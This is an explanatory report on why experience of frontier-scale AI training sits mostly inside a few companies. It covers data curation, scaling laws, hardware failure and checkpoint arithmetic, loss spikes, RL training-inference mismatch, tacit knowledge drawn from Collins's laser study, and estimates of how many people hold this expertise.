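# Experience of training frontier-scale AI models: why it is gained mostly inside AI companies, and what that means for safety work elsewhere

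## What is frontier-scale training experience?

Frontier-scale training means training an AI model with an amount of computation close to the largest in use at the time. A few companies do this, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and people in the field call them "the labs". People gain frontier-scale training experience by helping to run such a job, whether by choosing the data, keeping the machines running or deciding what to do when results fall short of the forecast. This experience matters to AI safety research, the effort to keep powerful models from doing serious harm, because some of that research concerns how models come to behave as they do, and much of that behavior develops during training.

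Frontier-scale models are mostly large language models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters using text split into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. "Compute" means processing power, which people count in chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs), chip-hours, or single arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. A training run is one complete execution of a training job, from launch to final model.

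### How a large model gets made

Training a model starts with data. Engineers collect text from the web, code and other sources, remove duplicates and junk, and decide in what proportions to mix the rest. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. People who do this work tend to rate it above everything else. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's guide to how it trained the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, ranks data curation well ahead of clever architecture. Intuition is not much help in choosing data. Adding scientific preprints can make a small model worse, even though they look like some of the best text available, apparently because their style is so narrow.

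Teams experiment by taking a design that already works, training small versions of it with one thing changed (the data mix, say, or the size of each adjustment to the parameters), and comparing the results. Practitioners call this an ablation. If a change helps, the team adds it to the baseline and tests the next change against that new baseline. Small experiments can inform a large run because of scaling laws. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls in a fairly regular way as compute and data grow. A team can therefore train a series of small models of different sizes, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate roughly what loss the large model should reach.

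The forecast is only good if the recipe behaves the same at every size, and Hugging Face found that some promising changes did not carry over from one size to another. Teams therefore do de-risking runs, which are smaller or shorter runs that test whether the planned large run will work. Hugging Face counts a change as de-risked once tests show that it improves the capabilities the team wants, or makes the model faster, lighter or more stable, without reducing performance by more than the team will accept.

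Most of the money goes to this preparation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. They put the share for final runs at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so the gap in computing operations is probably narrower than the gap in spending. Still, someone who has "trained frontier models" has quite likely spent more time on experiments than on final runs.

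The main pretraining run comes next. The software feeds the model trillions of tokens, the model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Chips fail during a job of this size, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state from which the run can restart. People watch the loss curve and the hardware, and decide whether to wait or restart when a reading looks odd. Hugging Face, for example, restarted SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens.

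Many teams now add a middle stage called "mid-training". *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes developers using selected data in this stage to improve the model's ability in particular subjects or to let it handle longer documents.

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions and carry out instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the team trains the model on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 8 trillion tokens of pretraining for SmolLM3, 3.2 trillion of mid-training and only 37.5 billion of post-training. These counts understate the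 work in post-training because RL also uses compute to generate the attempts. SmolLM3 is also a small model, and the split inside a frontier lab may be quite different.

Releasing a model is a separate stage with its own staff. OpenAI ran internal and external tests on GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, some of them with the production safeguards switched off. According to the company's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses the more advanced cybersecurity requests, a monitoring system stops actions that look unauthorised, and a limited set of organisations got the model before paying subscribers did.

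### The scale in 2026

Astra is also the obvious example of current scale. The public figures are incomplete, but the number of chips is reliable. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that this was its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas.

The duration and cost are much less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days and $500 million to $1 billion, with no source for the duration. The cost is calculated from the duration, so if one is wrong, so is the other. Running 100,000 chips day and night for that long takes 216 to 288 million chip-hours, at an assumed $2.50 to $3.50 each. There is some reason to doubt the duration. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, found that training times at the frontier have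 grown about 1.4-fold a year and would reach roughly nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would get a better result by starting later with better chips and methods. Extending that trend gives roughly seven months for a run in late 2026, about twice Infobae's figure. Perhaps OpenAI used more chips to finish sooner, or the 90 to 120 days cover only part of the training.

For total operations the best public number belongs to an older model. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP and lists it as the largest known run, in a summary that evidently predates Astra. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and an American executive order, since revoked, drew its line at 10^26. A common rule of thumb relates these totals to the model itself:

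C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens therefore needs about 9×10^21 FLOP, some 55,000 times less than Grok 4.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports the model in that example, along with a smaller one. The larger model is probably near the upper end of what a university group could attempt. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) is likely closer to the ordinary case, with models of 20 to 750 million parameters trained on two to four GPUs. The table compares single runs from both papers with Astra and prices every chip-hour at Infobae's rate, although this is a crude estimate because the chips differ.

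| Run | Chips | Time | Chip-hours | Rough chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Axios, Infobae) | over 100,000 | 90–120 days (unconfirmed) | 216–288 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 3 billion parameters (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*) | 160 | 40 hours | 6,300 | $16,000–22,000 |
| 1.7 billion parameters (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*) | 80 | 9.9 hours | 790 | $2,000–2,800 |
| 259 million parameters, shortest context (*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*) | 2 | about 14 hours | 28 | under $100 |

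A project costs several times as much as a single training run, because researchers repeat runs and compare variants. The labs do this too, with far larger experiments.

The compute needed for a frontier-scale run also keeps rising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by late 2025 one site could repeat the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, more than twenty times a month. At fivefold annual growth, a frontier run in 2024 used about a twenty-fifth of the compute of one in 2026. Someone who left a lab two years ago has experience with the frontier of that time, and how much of that experience still applies is an open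 question.

### Three skills under one name

"Training experience" runs together at least three abilities: operating the machinery, making the scientific decisions, and coordinating the people.

Operating the machinery involves splitting the model and its data over thousands of chips, because a large model does not fit on one, and keeping chips from sitting idle while others finish. Megatron-LM, a widely used program for this, has about 93,000 lines of code in its core alone, and Hugging Face rates it hard for beginners. A standard measure of success is utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports 39 to 42% on its 80 to 160 chips. Raising utilisation from 35 to 40% would save an eighth of the bill, which at Astra's scale would be around $100 million if Infobae's estimate is anywhere near right.

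The scientific decisions are about what to train and when to change course. One is how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it is trained on. The classic result, from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed training budget. Yet developers now routinely use hundreds or thousands, as *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* notes, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run for customers afterwards. SmolLM3 was trained on 11 trillion tokens, more than 3,600 per parameter. The choice depends on what the model is for, and no formula settles it. In "yolo runs", a team risks a large run on changes it has not fully tested. Managing these well is a coveted skill, according to *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter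 by a researcher who has led this kind of work outside the labs.

Coordination matters because everybody's work has to end up in one model. Interconnects describes organisations that do plenty of good research but fail to combine it, because a manager insists on a technique the experiments don't support or teams fight for a place in the final product. It recommends a small core team that makes the final choices on architecture and data, with larger groups around it for work such as gathering data and building tests. The article rests partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at the labs, so outsiders can't check much of it. But it fits with Hugging Face's report, based on its own projects, that two or three people with enough compute could probably now pretrain a model like Llama 3, Meta's large model of 2024.

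That last claim is a serious reason to doubt that this expertise is very scarce. But it concerns the main pretraining work on a model whose design is public and whose scale is now far below the frontier. Repeating a known recipe, which two or three people can do, is a different job from finding the next one at 25 times the compute.

### Pretraining people and post-training people

Few people have all of this experience, and the sharpest divide is between pretraining and post-training. According to Interconnects, a lab makes only a few big pretraining runs a year, so improvements have to be ready when one starts. Post-training can improve more or less continuously. A pretraining researcher may therefore see a handful of full-scale launches in several years, while a post-training researcher may see hundreds of smaller ones.

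Tülu 3, a post-training project at the nonprofit Ai2, ran from mid-July to November 2024. The team started from pretrained Llama 3.1 models that Meta had released and evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. Around 80% of its experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version, normally on 8 or 32 GPUs for less than a day. Only a handful used the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on 256 GPUs for several days. Results carried over well from small models to large ones, and much better than Hugging Face found in pretraining. Interconnects concludes that post-training is far more approachable than pretraining for organisations outside the frontier, "though still extremely hard".

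Labs divide the work even within post-training, and teams for reasoning models are often separate from the rest. A person can do excellent RL work at a lab for years without ever launching a pretraining run, so "worked at a frontier lab" on a CV doesn't show which kinds of training work the person can do.

Fine-tuning and building evaluations are different skills from frontier-scale training, though they are easily confused with it. Fine-tuning a small open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, teaches a person a lot about data and about how models respond to training. But the model's developers have already dealt with the cluster and the pretraining recipe, and a mistake wastes an afternoon. People who build evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do or whether it misbehaves, need a model to test and a good idea of what to look for, but they need not have trained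 the model themselves. Both skills are valuable in safety work, and someone can be excellent at either without knowing what to do when the loss suddenly rises in the sixth week of a run on 100,000 chips.

Such a person lacks, among other things, tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people acquire by doing a task or by working beside someone who can do it. Written instructions convey only part of it. A cookbook, for example, can give the kneading time but not the feel of dough that has been kneaded enough. Even Hugging Face, which wrote a book-length guide, calls training language models "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year.

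## What do people learn from running a very large training job that papers do not teach?

The best public record of this work is the logbook Meta released with OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 992 GPUs and meant to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures. For each one, the team paused the run, tested the machines, removed any that looked faulty and resumed from the last checkpoint. The team swapped out more than 100 machines over the same period, far more than the manual restarts could account for, so the researchers estimated that another 70 or more restarts had happened automatically.

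Such records are scarce. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of open models with up to 40 billion parameters, says that teams have released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions".

Most of Meta's trouble came from hardware failures and an unstable loss, and people who run large jobs today still spend a lot of time on both. They also have to judge how well small experiments predict a large run. Since RL became a big part of training, they have also had to make sure that two programs running the same model produce matching results.

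### Keeping a run alive

In a large training job, every chip usually works on its share of a step, and none can start the next step until all have finished. If one chip fails, the whole job stops and goes back to the last checkpoint. Failures are a small nuisance in a university cluster, but in a cluster of 100,000 chips they are constant, even if any given part breaks only once in several years.

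A 2024 run gives the best public figures for working out how constant. Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware trouble caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Since 54 days is 1,296 hours, the mean time between failures was

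1,296 ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

Multiplying by the number of chips gives about 50,700 chip-hours per failure, so a single chip would run for almost six years before stopping the job. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would stop every 30 minutes.

How much work this costs depends on how often the team saves a checkpoint. Saving takes time, and so does repeating whatever the chips did since the last save. If S is the time to save, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between saves, then saving takes up a share S/T of the time. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average, so repeated work takes up a share T/2M. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the standard formula:

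T = √(2 × S × M)

Meta did not publish how long a save took, but its other figures give an upper limit. Each GPU saved at most 4 GB, and the storage system could sustain 2 TB a second, so a full save took at most about 33 seconds. The table uses 33 seconds for both clusters, which assumes that the larger one has proportionally faster storage.

| | Llama 3 run (2024), 16,384 chips | 100,000 chips at the same failure rate per chip |
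|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Failures per day | 8 | 47 |
| Best interval between checkpoints | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Work repeated after each failure, on average | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Share of time lost to saving and repeating | 7.7% | 19% |
| The same loss as a number of idle chips | about 1,260 | about 19,000 |

A training job with six times as many chips wastes fifteen times as much chip time. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the low end of Infobae's assumption for Astra, 19,000 idle chips cost more than $1 million a day.

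The formula also leaves out the time it takes to restart the job, which is the bigger problem at 100,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience. Recovery took up to 10 minutes, even after extensive engineering work to shorten it. Just re-establishing the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute recovery leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time, without counting the work that has to be repeated. Meta therefore divided the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs that each train a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and recovers while the others keep training. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80%.

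The 18 minutes between failures is shorter than the 30 that Llama 3's rate predicts, and the published figures conflict on which is typical. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another. They also describe a 32,000-GPU job with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, which at eight chips per server would mean a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 chips. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate of just under half an hour, based only on failures of network links that each last five years on average. Smaller jobs vary even more. According to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, the 384-GPU run for the open model BLOOM lost one or two GPUs a week, close to Llama 3's rate. But *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, which is about six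 times as many failures per chip. The weak point of the calculation is therefore the assumption that the failure rate per chip stays the same. The rate depends on the age of the hardware, how well people maintain it and what they count as a failure.

Good practice can achieve better results than the table shows. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, ran a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs and spent 97% of the time in useful training. Teams can keep spare copies of the model's state in other machines' memory, or save it to disk while training continues. They choose among these methods by experience. *FailBench* (2026), which lists the methods, reports that practitioners still have no quantitative basis for making that choice on a given cluster.

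Much of the learning happens in finding the one bad machine among thousands, which the published formula doesn't help with. A slow chip is harder to spot than a dead one, and Meta found with Llama 3 that a single slow GPU could hold back thousands of others. *MCCL* gives an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion. Some oddities aren't faults, such as the 1 to 2% variation in Llama 3's training speed over the day, which happened because the chips ran slower in the midday heat. Someone who didn't know that could easily spend an afternoon looking for a bug.

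The hardest faults are silent data corruptions, in which a chip returns a wrong number and reports no error. Google estimated that one occurred every week or two during the training of its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical problems of this general kind caused 37 interruptions, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers used the position of those parameters in the model to identify the server that held them.

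Much of this skill has since moved into software. The OPT team restarted its run by hand at least 35 times in two months, while the Llama 3 team needed significant manual work only three times in 54 days, on 16 times as many chips. Salpekar and colleagues tested a diagnostic program by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Those test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs each, so the result may slightly overstate the program's accuracy. Even so, someone joining Meta's training team today probably learns much less about finding failed machines than the OPT team did.

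### Telling a bug from a modelling problem

The loss curve can go wrong even when all the chips seem fine. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) defines a loss spike as a sudden rise in a loss that had been falling normally, with no recovery for some time. The curve looks much the same whether the cause is a faulty chip, a mistake in the code, a stretch of strange data or a learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the parameters) that is too high.

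A team can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. It can rerun the same steps on the same data with every source of randomness switched off. If two identical runs give different results, the hardware is suspect. Meta looks for silent corruption this way. A team can also split the model across the chips in a different pattern, which should leave the loss unchanged. The Llama 3 team found several numerical errors by comparing such layouts. If the spike still appears after these tests, the cause is probably the data or the recipe. But every rerun takes machines away from training, and exact repetition means switching off some of the fastest code, so people need to make a good guess at the cause before they start testing.

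OpenAI described an example in a recorded conversation of April 2025 between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three people who worked on GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. During the run, a crash recurred about once in every hundred or thousand steps, which was rare enough to tolerate. The team also had several other unsolved problems, with symptoms that seemed unrelated. They voted on the likely cause, and the true one "got the least votes", according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made set of notes with quotations. The cause was a bug in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the free software library that much of the field uses. OpenAI ran its own fast code for most operations and used PyTorch's only in a few rare cases, so it was using a path through the code that hardly anyone else used. An engineer found the faulty line by reading the code,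 and one fix cleared all the symptoms. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that the bug also silently produced wrong results.

It's a single anecdote that OpenAI told about itself, with no technical report to support it, but it's easier to believe because it isn't especially flattering.

Experience made the team refuse to ignore a crash it could have tolerated, but oddly did not lead the team to the right guess.

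Refusing to ignore any problem isn't a workable rule either. The GPT-4.5 team said a run looks really bad and then turns out fine about half the time. Deciphr AI quotes a description of the daily monitoring as "reading tea leaves". OpenAI almost always starts a large run with some problems unsolved, because fixing them all first would delay it too long. The software used to train GPT-4 was also no longer adequate for GPT-4.5, which needed more computing power than one cluster could supply. The team saw more failures, and more kinds of failure, than on smaller runs. The failure rate was high early on, while the hardware was new, and dropped a lot later.

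When the recipe is at fault, teams often stop a spike without learning its cause. The OPT team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, which usually worked. Two internal readings tended to go wrong along with the loss, so the team learned to restart from checkpoints where both still looked healthy. They also tried a simpler training algorithm mid-run, but progress stalled and they switched back. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a blunter method of going back to the last checkpoint before the spike and skipping the next billion tokens. The Falcon team also found that many web-based monitoring tools show only a sample of the readings and can hide a spike completely, so they built their own.

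By 2024 loss spikes were less of a problem, at least for Meta. The Llama 3 team saw few of them and never had to step in to correct one. But it had chosen a fairly conventional design, and a team that tries something newer may have more trouble with them.

### How far to trust a small experiment

Llama 3 is also the best-documented case of small experiments being a good guide to a large run. Meta trained models with budgets between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and used the results to choose the size of a model with a budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times that of the largest experiment. Extrapolating from the experiments gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters. Performance also became less sensitive to model size as budgets grew, so a moderate error in the size would have done little harm.

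Loss is easier to predict than what a model will be able to do, which is what people want to know, so Meta forecast its large model's test scores in two steps. It first predicted how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, then converted that into a score using data from the small models and its older, larger Llama 2 models. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, was only slightly too low. Small models alone provide little data on scores near the top of the range, so a company that has already trained large models can forecast the next one with better data.

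OpenAI had a more mixed experience with GPT-4.5. The team began preparing about a year before the run and did several very large de-risking runs, and the loss followed the forecast. But some components that had looked good in small tests scaled differently than the team expected, and the finished model had abilities nobody had predicted. Such cases teach practitioners which kinds of small-scale results tend to hold at larger scale. Outsiders mostly can't learn this because the labs seldom publish the ideas that failed.

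Small runs are nearly useless for finding rare faults. A de-risking run on 1,000 chips for a day uses 24,000 chip-hours. At the Llama 3 rate of one failure per 50,700 chip-hours, it will probably finish without a failure, while a job on 100,000 chips would average 47 that day. Silent data corruption is rarer still, and Meta blamed it for six interruptions in about 21 million chip-hours. At that rate, it would interrupt a 1,000-chip job once every five months or so on average, and a 100,000-chip job every day and a half.

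Even teams with very large clusters can run few experiments at full scale. Salpekar and colleagues would have liked to repeat their recovery measurements to filter out noise, but the experiments used too many resources. They used 256 GPUs to test whether their new method harms the model, then extrapolated to larger runs. The method may well be harmless at full size, but the evidence comes from a small experiment.

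### When the two halves of RL drift apart

RL adds a problem that pretraining doesn't have. One program generates the model's attempts and another adjusts the parameters, because the two tasks need different software to run quickly. Both programs load the same parameters, but they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and the two programs use different orders and sometimes different precision. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the learning method assumes the model being trained wrote the attempts, although strictly speaking a slightly different model wrote them.

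The generating program and the training program usually give a token almost the same probability. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles text, images and sound, the average difference was around 0.001. But training often collapsed because of a few tokens, or even one. The generating program might give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the training program gave it about 0.01. The first remedies only delayed the collapse by a few steps. Strictly filtering noisy samples out of training worked better.

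A common correction multiplies each token's influence by the ratio

r = p(train) ÷ p(generate)

where each p is the probability that one of the programs gives to that token. For the token above, r is 0.01 ÷ 0.4, or 0.025, so the correction almost silences it. The trouble is that the model wrote the rest of its answer after that token. Every later token continues a text that the training program would hardly ever have produced, and the correction does nothing about that.

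Researchers still disagree about the root cause. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses a generating program that matches the training program exactly to compare runs with and without the mismatch. It reports that the mismatch is a significant factor in collapse on its own. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes the mismatch as growing during training as the updates get noisier. Its remedy is to lower the learning rate when the model's answers suddenly get longer, which it reports is an early warning sign. The two findings are compatible if rounding starts the mismatch and noisy updates widen it. That still doesn't settle what an engineer should do when a run starts to go wrong. Rewriting the generating program, filtering tokens and lowering the learning rate all have published support, but they require very different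 amounts of work.

### Tacit, secret or already published?

A study of lasers is a major source of the idea that papers can't fully convey a technical skill. In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had got the first one working in 1968 and kept it classified for two years. The device was small and cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built one before could assemble the simple version in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone from one.

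The Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives a simple example of what went wrong when people built a laser from only a circuit diagram. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a heavy capacitor mounted on a metal frame, close to the top electrode. People who had only the diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long and its inductance too high for the laser to work. The written instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory failed to machine its electrodes to the shape in the equations it had received, but electrodes that another laboratory filed roughly by hand worked, and so did the aluminium banister rail that an American laboratory used.

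The laser study is an imperfect guide to AI training because it mixes knowledge that was tacit with knowledge that people kept to themselves. One member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, later distinguished concealed knowledge, the tricks that people won't share or that journals have no room for, from several kinds that stay hidden even when everybody is open. An expert may not think to mention a detail that a newcomer doesn't know to ask about. People can learn some things only by seeing or feeling them. Some habits matter though nobody has noticed that they do, and people have some abilities, like speaking grammatically, that they can't explain. The table sorts training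 know-how along these lines, though the classification is a judgement and some rows could go elsewhere.

| Know-how | Why an outsider may lack it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates and checkpoint intervals | Few people had clusters large enough to measure them | Published |
| Going back and skipping data after a spike | A trick of the trade | Published by 2023 |
| The mismatch between RL programs | The cause was hard to recognise | Published, with the cause in dispute |
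| The size and data mix of GPT-4.5 | OpenAI conceals it | Secret |
| Ideas that failed in large runs | Labs have little reason to publish them | Mostly secret |
| Judging whether an odd reading matters | People struggle to put it into words | Mostly tacit |

Only the knowledge in the last row is fully tacit, and even that is shrinking. Each time someone puts a warning sign into words, such as answers that suddenly get longer, judgement becomes a rule that a program can apply. Secrecy probably accounts for more of the gap than the laser comparison suggests, though nobody outside the labs can measure how much.

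OPT is a partial test of this. Meta's team largely copied the published settings of GPT-3, and its model roughly matched the original on 10 of the 14 tasks in the main comparison. So a capable team could reproduce a famous model mostly from a paper, which none of Collins's laser builders had managed. Private contact between researchers at the two companies may have helped. The team still had to deal with failures, restart the run and change the learning rate partway through, but they had good reason from the paper to think the model could work. Collins describes how much this knowledge helps with another laser, which takes so much patience to start that a builder who didn't know it could work would give up.

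Software is also easier to copy than a laser. A laboratory that copied a TEA laser could get every visible part right and still fail, whereas a copy of a training program is identical to the original. Collins lists this kind of packaging, which lets people use a technique without having the skill themselves, as one of the ways a difficult craft becomes routine. In the GPT-4.5 conversation, Altman said that the model had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, and asked his team how few could now retrain GPT-4. The answer was perhaps five to ten. That was an off-the-cuff estimate, and those people would have OpenAI's code, its clusters and nearby colleagues who had done it before. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open project with less of this support, which trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs and had hardware trouble almost every week, even with four spare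 machines ready.

Some knowledge is hard to get even though it is neither tacit nor secret. Anyone can read how Meta traced a corrupted parameter to a single server, but practising that kind of diagnosis takes a cluster large enough for such faults to occur. The laser builders could at least fail a few times, but in training, only those who own the chips get the chance to fail at full scale. Each new generation of hardware also brings faults that nobody has written up yet.

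## How concentrated is the experience, and why does it stay in a few companies?

Nobody keeps a register of the people who have trained large models, so any count has to start from researchers' lists of the models and who made them.

Academic teams made around 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). By 2022, teams drawn only from industry made around 81%. The paper covers about 650 notable models, meaning ones that were highly cited, historically important or the best at some task when they came out. A model counts as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. The paper excludes models that were notable only because many people used them, since those come mostly from companies, so biased selection probably doesn't explain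 the result.

The gap was even wider for language models. Developers released 23 models with more than a billion parameters in 2022, of which companies made 16 without outside partners and universities made one. The largest comparable model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which works on protein sequences. Even with a government supercomputer, its makers used less than 1% of the compute used to train industry's largest model.

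The newest count is in the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Industry made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. Academia made one, and the rest were collaborations or came from other organisations. OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, together more than half of the total. The 91.6% covers notable models of every size, so it isn't an update of the 81%. A company can also turn one pretrained model into several products, so OpenAI's 19 models don't necessarily represent 19 pretraining runs.

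A count of very large runs comes closer to measuring experience. According to Epoch AI, the first model to use more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. If the trend holds, there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. That would mean about 30 chances worldwide in two years to help train a model of that size, although the dataset includes only public models whose compute can be estimated. The number of models above any fixed threshold also grows quickly. The 10^26 threshold is already only a fifth of the estimated compute for Grok 4, so more companies will pass it without getting any closer to the largest runs of their time.

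### How many people?

Estimates of the number of people are much weaker. In a 2025 Reuters story carried by Gulf Times, eight sources put the elite group of AI researchers at anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand. The story gives no method for the estimate. The sources were also describing researchers whose individual work could determine whether a model succeeds or fails, and such a researcher may never have run a large training job. There seems to be no published headcount, with a stated method, of people who have frontier-scale training experience.

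Team sizes allow a crude guess at how many people have this experience. Nick Joseph, who led pretraining at Anthropic, managed more than 40 people when he spoke to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in May 2024. Ruoming Pang oversaw more than 100 engineers working on Apple's language models, according to Business Today. The Chinese company DeepSeek credited 148 people with research and engineering on its V3 model. If between five and fifteen companies have teams of 40 to 150, the total is 200 to 2,250 people.

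This estimate leaves out everyone who has moved to other work, and it is probably low for OpenAI, where GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people. It is far too high as a count of people who could run the whole job, because most team members will have done only one part of it. DeepSeek's paper on R1, its reasoning model, lists 18 core contributors out of 194. Groups of that size at the same number of companies would total 90 to 270 people. But R1 was a post-training project, and each company decides who counts as a core contributor, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

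### Few runs, small teams

The most obvious reason for the concentration is cost. Lambda, a cloud provider, estimated that GPT-3 cost over $4.6 million to train in 2020, and Sam Altman later put GPT-4 at "more than" $100 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. By these figures, GPT-4 cost over twenty times as much as its predecessor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected billion-dollar models in 2024 and possibly a $10 billion one in 2025. He was probably too early, since even GPT-6 Astra may have cost no more than $1 billion.

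Estimates like these usually cover only the final run. Epoch AI, for example, multiplies the chip-hours by the depreciated cost of the hardware, then adds 23% for networking and the cost of energy. Salaries and experiments are extra. A philanthropist could perhaps pay for one final run, but a team learns the work over several runs, and most of the spending goes on the experiments between them.

Universities also lack the staff to train large models. Besiroglu and colleagues describe running a large cluster as a discipline of its own that needs dedicated staff, whereas doctoral students in machine learning often work alone or in small teams. The researchers also compared leading papers on language processing and found that those from industry often dealt with splitting a model across chips, saving memory or keeping training stable, while those from academia rarely did. A student can therefore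 finish an excellent doctorate without working on the problems that training engineers routinely face.

Places are limited even inside the labs, because there are only a few main pretraining runs a year and the core team that settles the architecture and the data mix doesn't grow much with the company. According to Interconnects, expanding that team "seems impossible". The article recommends putting the team in one room, because best practice changes too fast for slower ways of sharing it. It also says the best employees will inevitably have a lot of know-how that their colleagues lack. New recruits can pick up some of this by sitting near them, but people outside the company can't.

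Joseph gave a related reason in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He said the main bottlenecks at Anthropic were people and time, because the company already had quite a lot of compute and data. Some experiments took a day and others months. Hiring more researchers helps only partly, because each experiment may depend on understanding the last one.

He also said that people scaling up a model for the first time often make mistakes that keep it from improving with more compute. A model that had reached some fundamental limit would look the same. A team that has completed several successful runs knows roughly how much improvement to expect and will suspect a mistake. A new team may conclude that the approach has stopped working, or spend months looking for an error that doesn't exist.

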